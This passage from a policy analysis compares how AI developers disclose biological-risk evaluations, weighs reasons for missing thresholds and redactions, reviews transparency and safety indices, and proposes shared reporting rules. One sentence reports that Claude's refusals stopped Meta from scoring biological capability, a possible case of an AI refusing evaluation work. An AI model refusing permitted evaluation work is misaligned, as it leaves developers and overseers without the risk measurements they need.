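xAI's missing threshold is harder to explain. The company can hardly have thought the number hazardous, having suggested one itself. In August 2025 xAI (2025) still described its framework as outlining "quantitative thresholds". SB 53 took effect the following January, and a number is easier to breach than a promise about what a company "may" do, which points to legal caution. But the August 2025 text already used "may", a month before the law was signed, and the company could simply have decided that old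 benchmarks were no longer worth a fixed threshold. The published versions cannot separate these explanations.

Meta's silence on novel weapons in July could mean that it ran no full assessment, that it ran one and left out the conclusion, or that it thought the new deployment did not need one. Meta could say which in one sentence. Less testing is the easiest explanation for a company to confirm, because admitting it reveals nothing dangerous, but it is also embarrassing.

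Commercial secrecy and hazard are the hardest two reasons to tell apart, because a company could withhold a set of biological questions for either one.

One gap has a clear cause outside the company that wrote the report, since Claude's refusals prevented Meta from scoring its biological ability.

### What the independent ratings measure

Two well-known projects rate developers' openness or safety practices, but neither gives a separate score for biological disclosure.

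*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) scores 13 companies against a list of indicators. Its researchers gather information on each company, then let it clarify its practices. The average score was 40 out of 100, down markedly from the year before, according to Stanford University (2025). Aigazine lists Anthropic at 46, Google at 41, OpenAI at 35 and Meta at 31. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* shows that, among the six companies scored every year since 2023, Meta and OpenAI fell from the top two places to the bottom two.

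The index covers many subjects, including training data and environmental impact, so a company could gain or lose many points without changing what it publishes about virology. The index is also out of date for this purpose. Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) lists Meta's Llama 4 and xAI's Grok 3 among the models scored, so Meta's score of 31 does not reflect its Muse Spark reports.

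The newer rating is Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July. An independent panel assesses nine companies in six areas, including risk assessment and information sharing. According to eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026), Anthropic came first with 2.66 (a C+), ahead of OpenAI with 2.28 and Google DeepMind with 2.01; xAI received an F. Meta rose from sixth place to fourth, while xAI fell from fourth to seventh.

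Some of its detailed findings match the comparison above. OpenAI led on risk assessment, helped by its broad set of tests and its work with outside testers. The full report, Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), found that the five companies' frameworks had become fuller but sometimes lacked quantitative thresholds and genuinely independent audits. xAI's F is a reason to read the Grok 4.6 card carefully, but it is not evidence that a particular virology score is wrong, because the overall grade also covers governance and technical research and predates the card.

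### Proposals for common rules

The Frontier Model Forum's March 2025 reporting tiers are the closest thing to a common rule written for biological tests. Most of the details on which developers differ fall in the public tier. In July, Meta published less about sample sizes than the tiers call for, and more about elicitation than the Forum's experts could agree to make public. But the Forum presents the tiers as preliminary, and no company has to follow them.

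The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of Frontier AI-Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025) classifies the safeguards that developers use against biological misuse. If developers shared these categories, a company could state that it had a certain kind of safeguard but was withholding the details, and readers could compare that with what its rivals disclosed. xAI (2025) cited the Forum's best practices in its December 2025 framework, but the June 2026 version dropped the reference.

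METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) is a template written from the viewpoint of an imaginary developer, with a section on the contents of model reports. A standard clause on redaction would fit in that section, and companies that copied the template would then mark their redactions in the same way.

SB 53's redaction clause is binding, but it lets each company choose what to remove. When several developers use the same test, the organization that wrote it could make part of that choice for all of them. For example, SecureBio could list the facts that every report on its virology test should include, such as the number of questions, the model version, how refusals were handled and the experts' average. SecureBio knows the questions, so it is better placed than most developers to judge which details would help an attacker, and it has no competing model to protect.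 Developers would still decide what to publish about their private tests.
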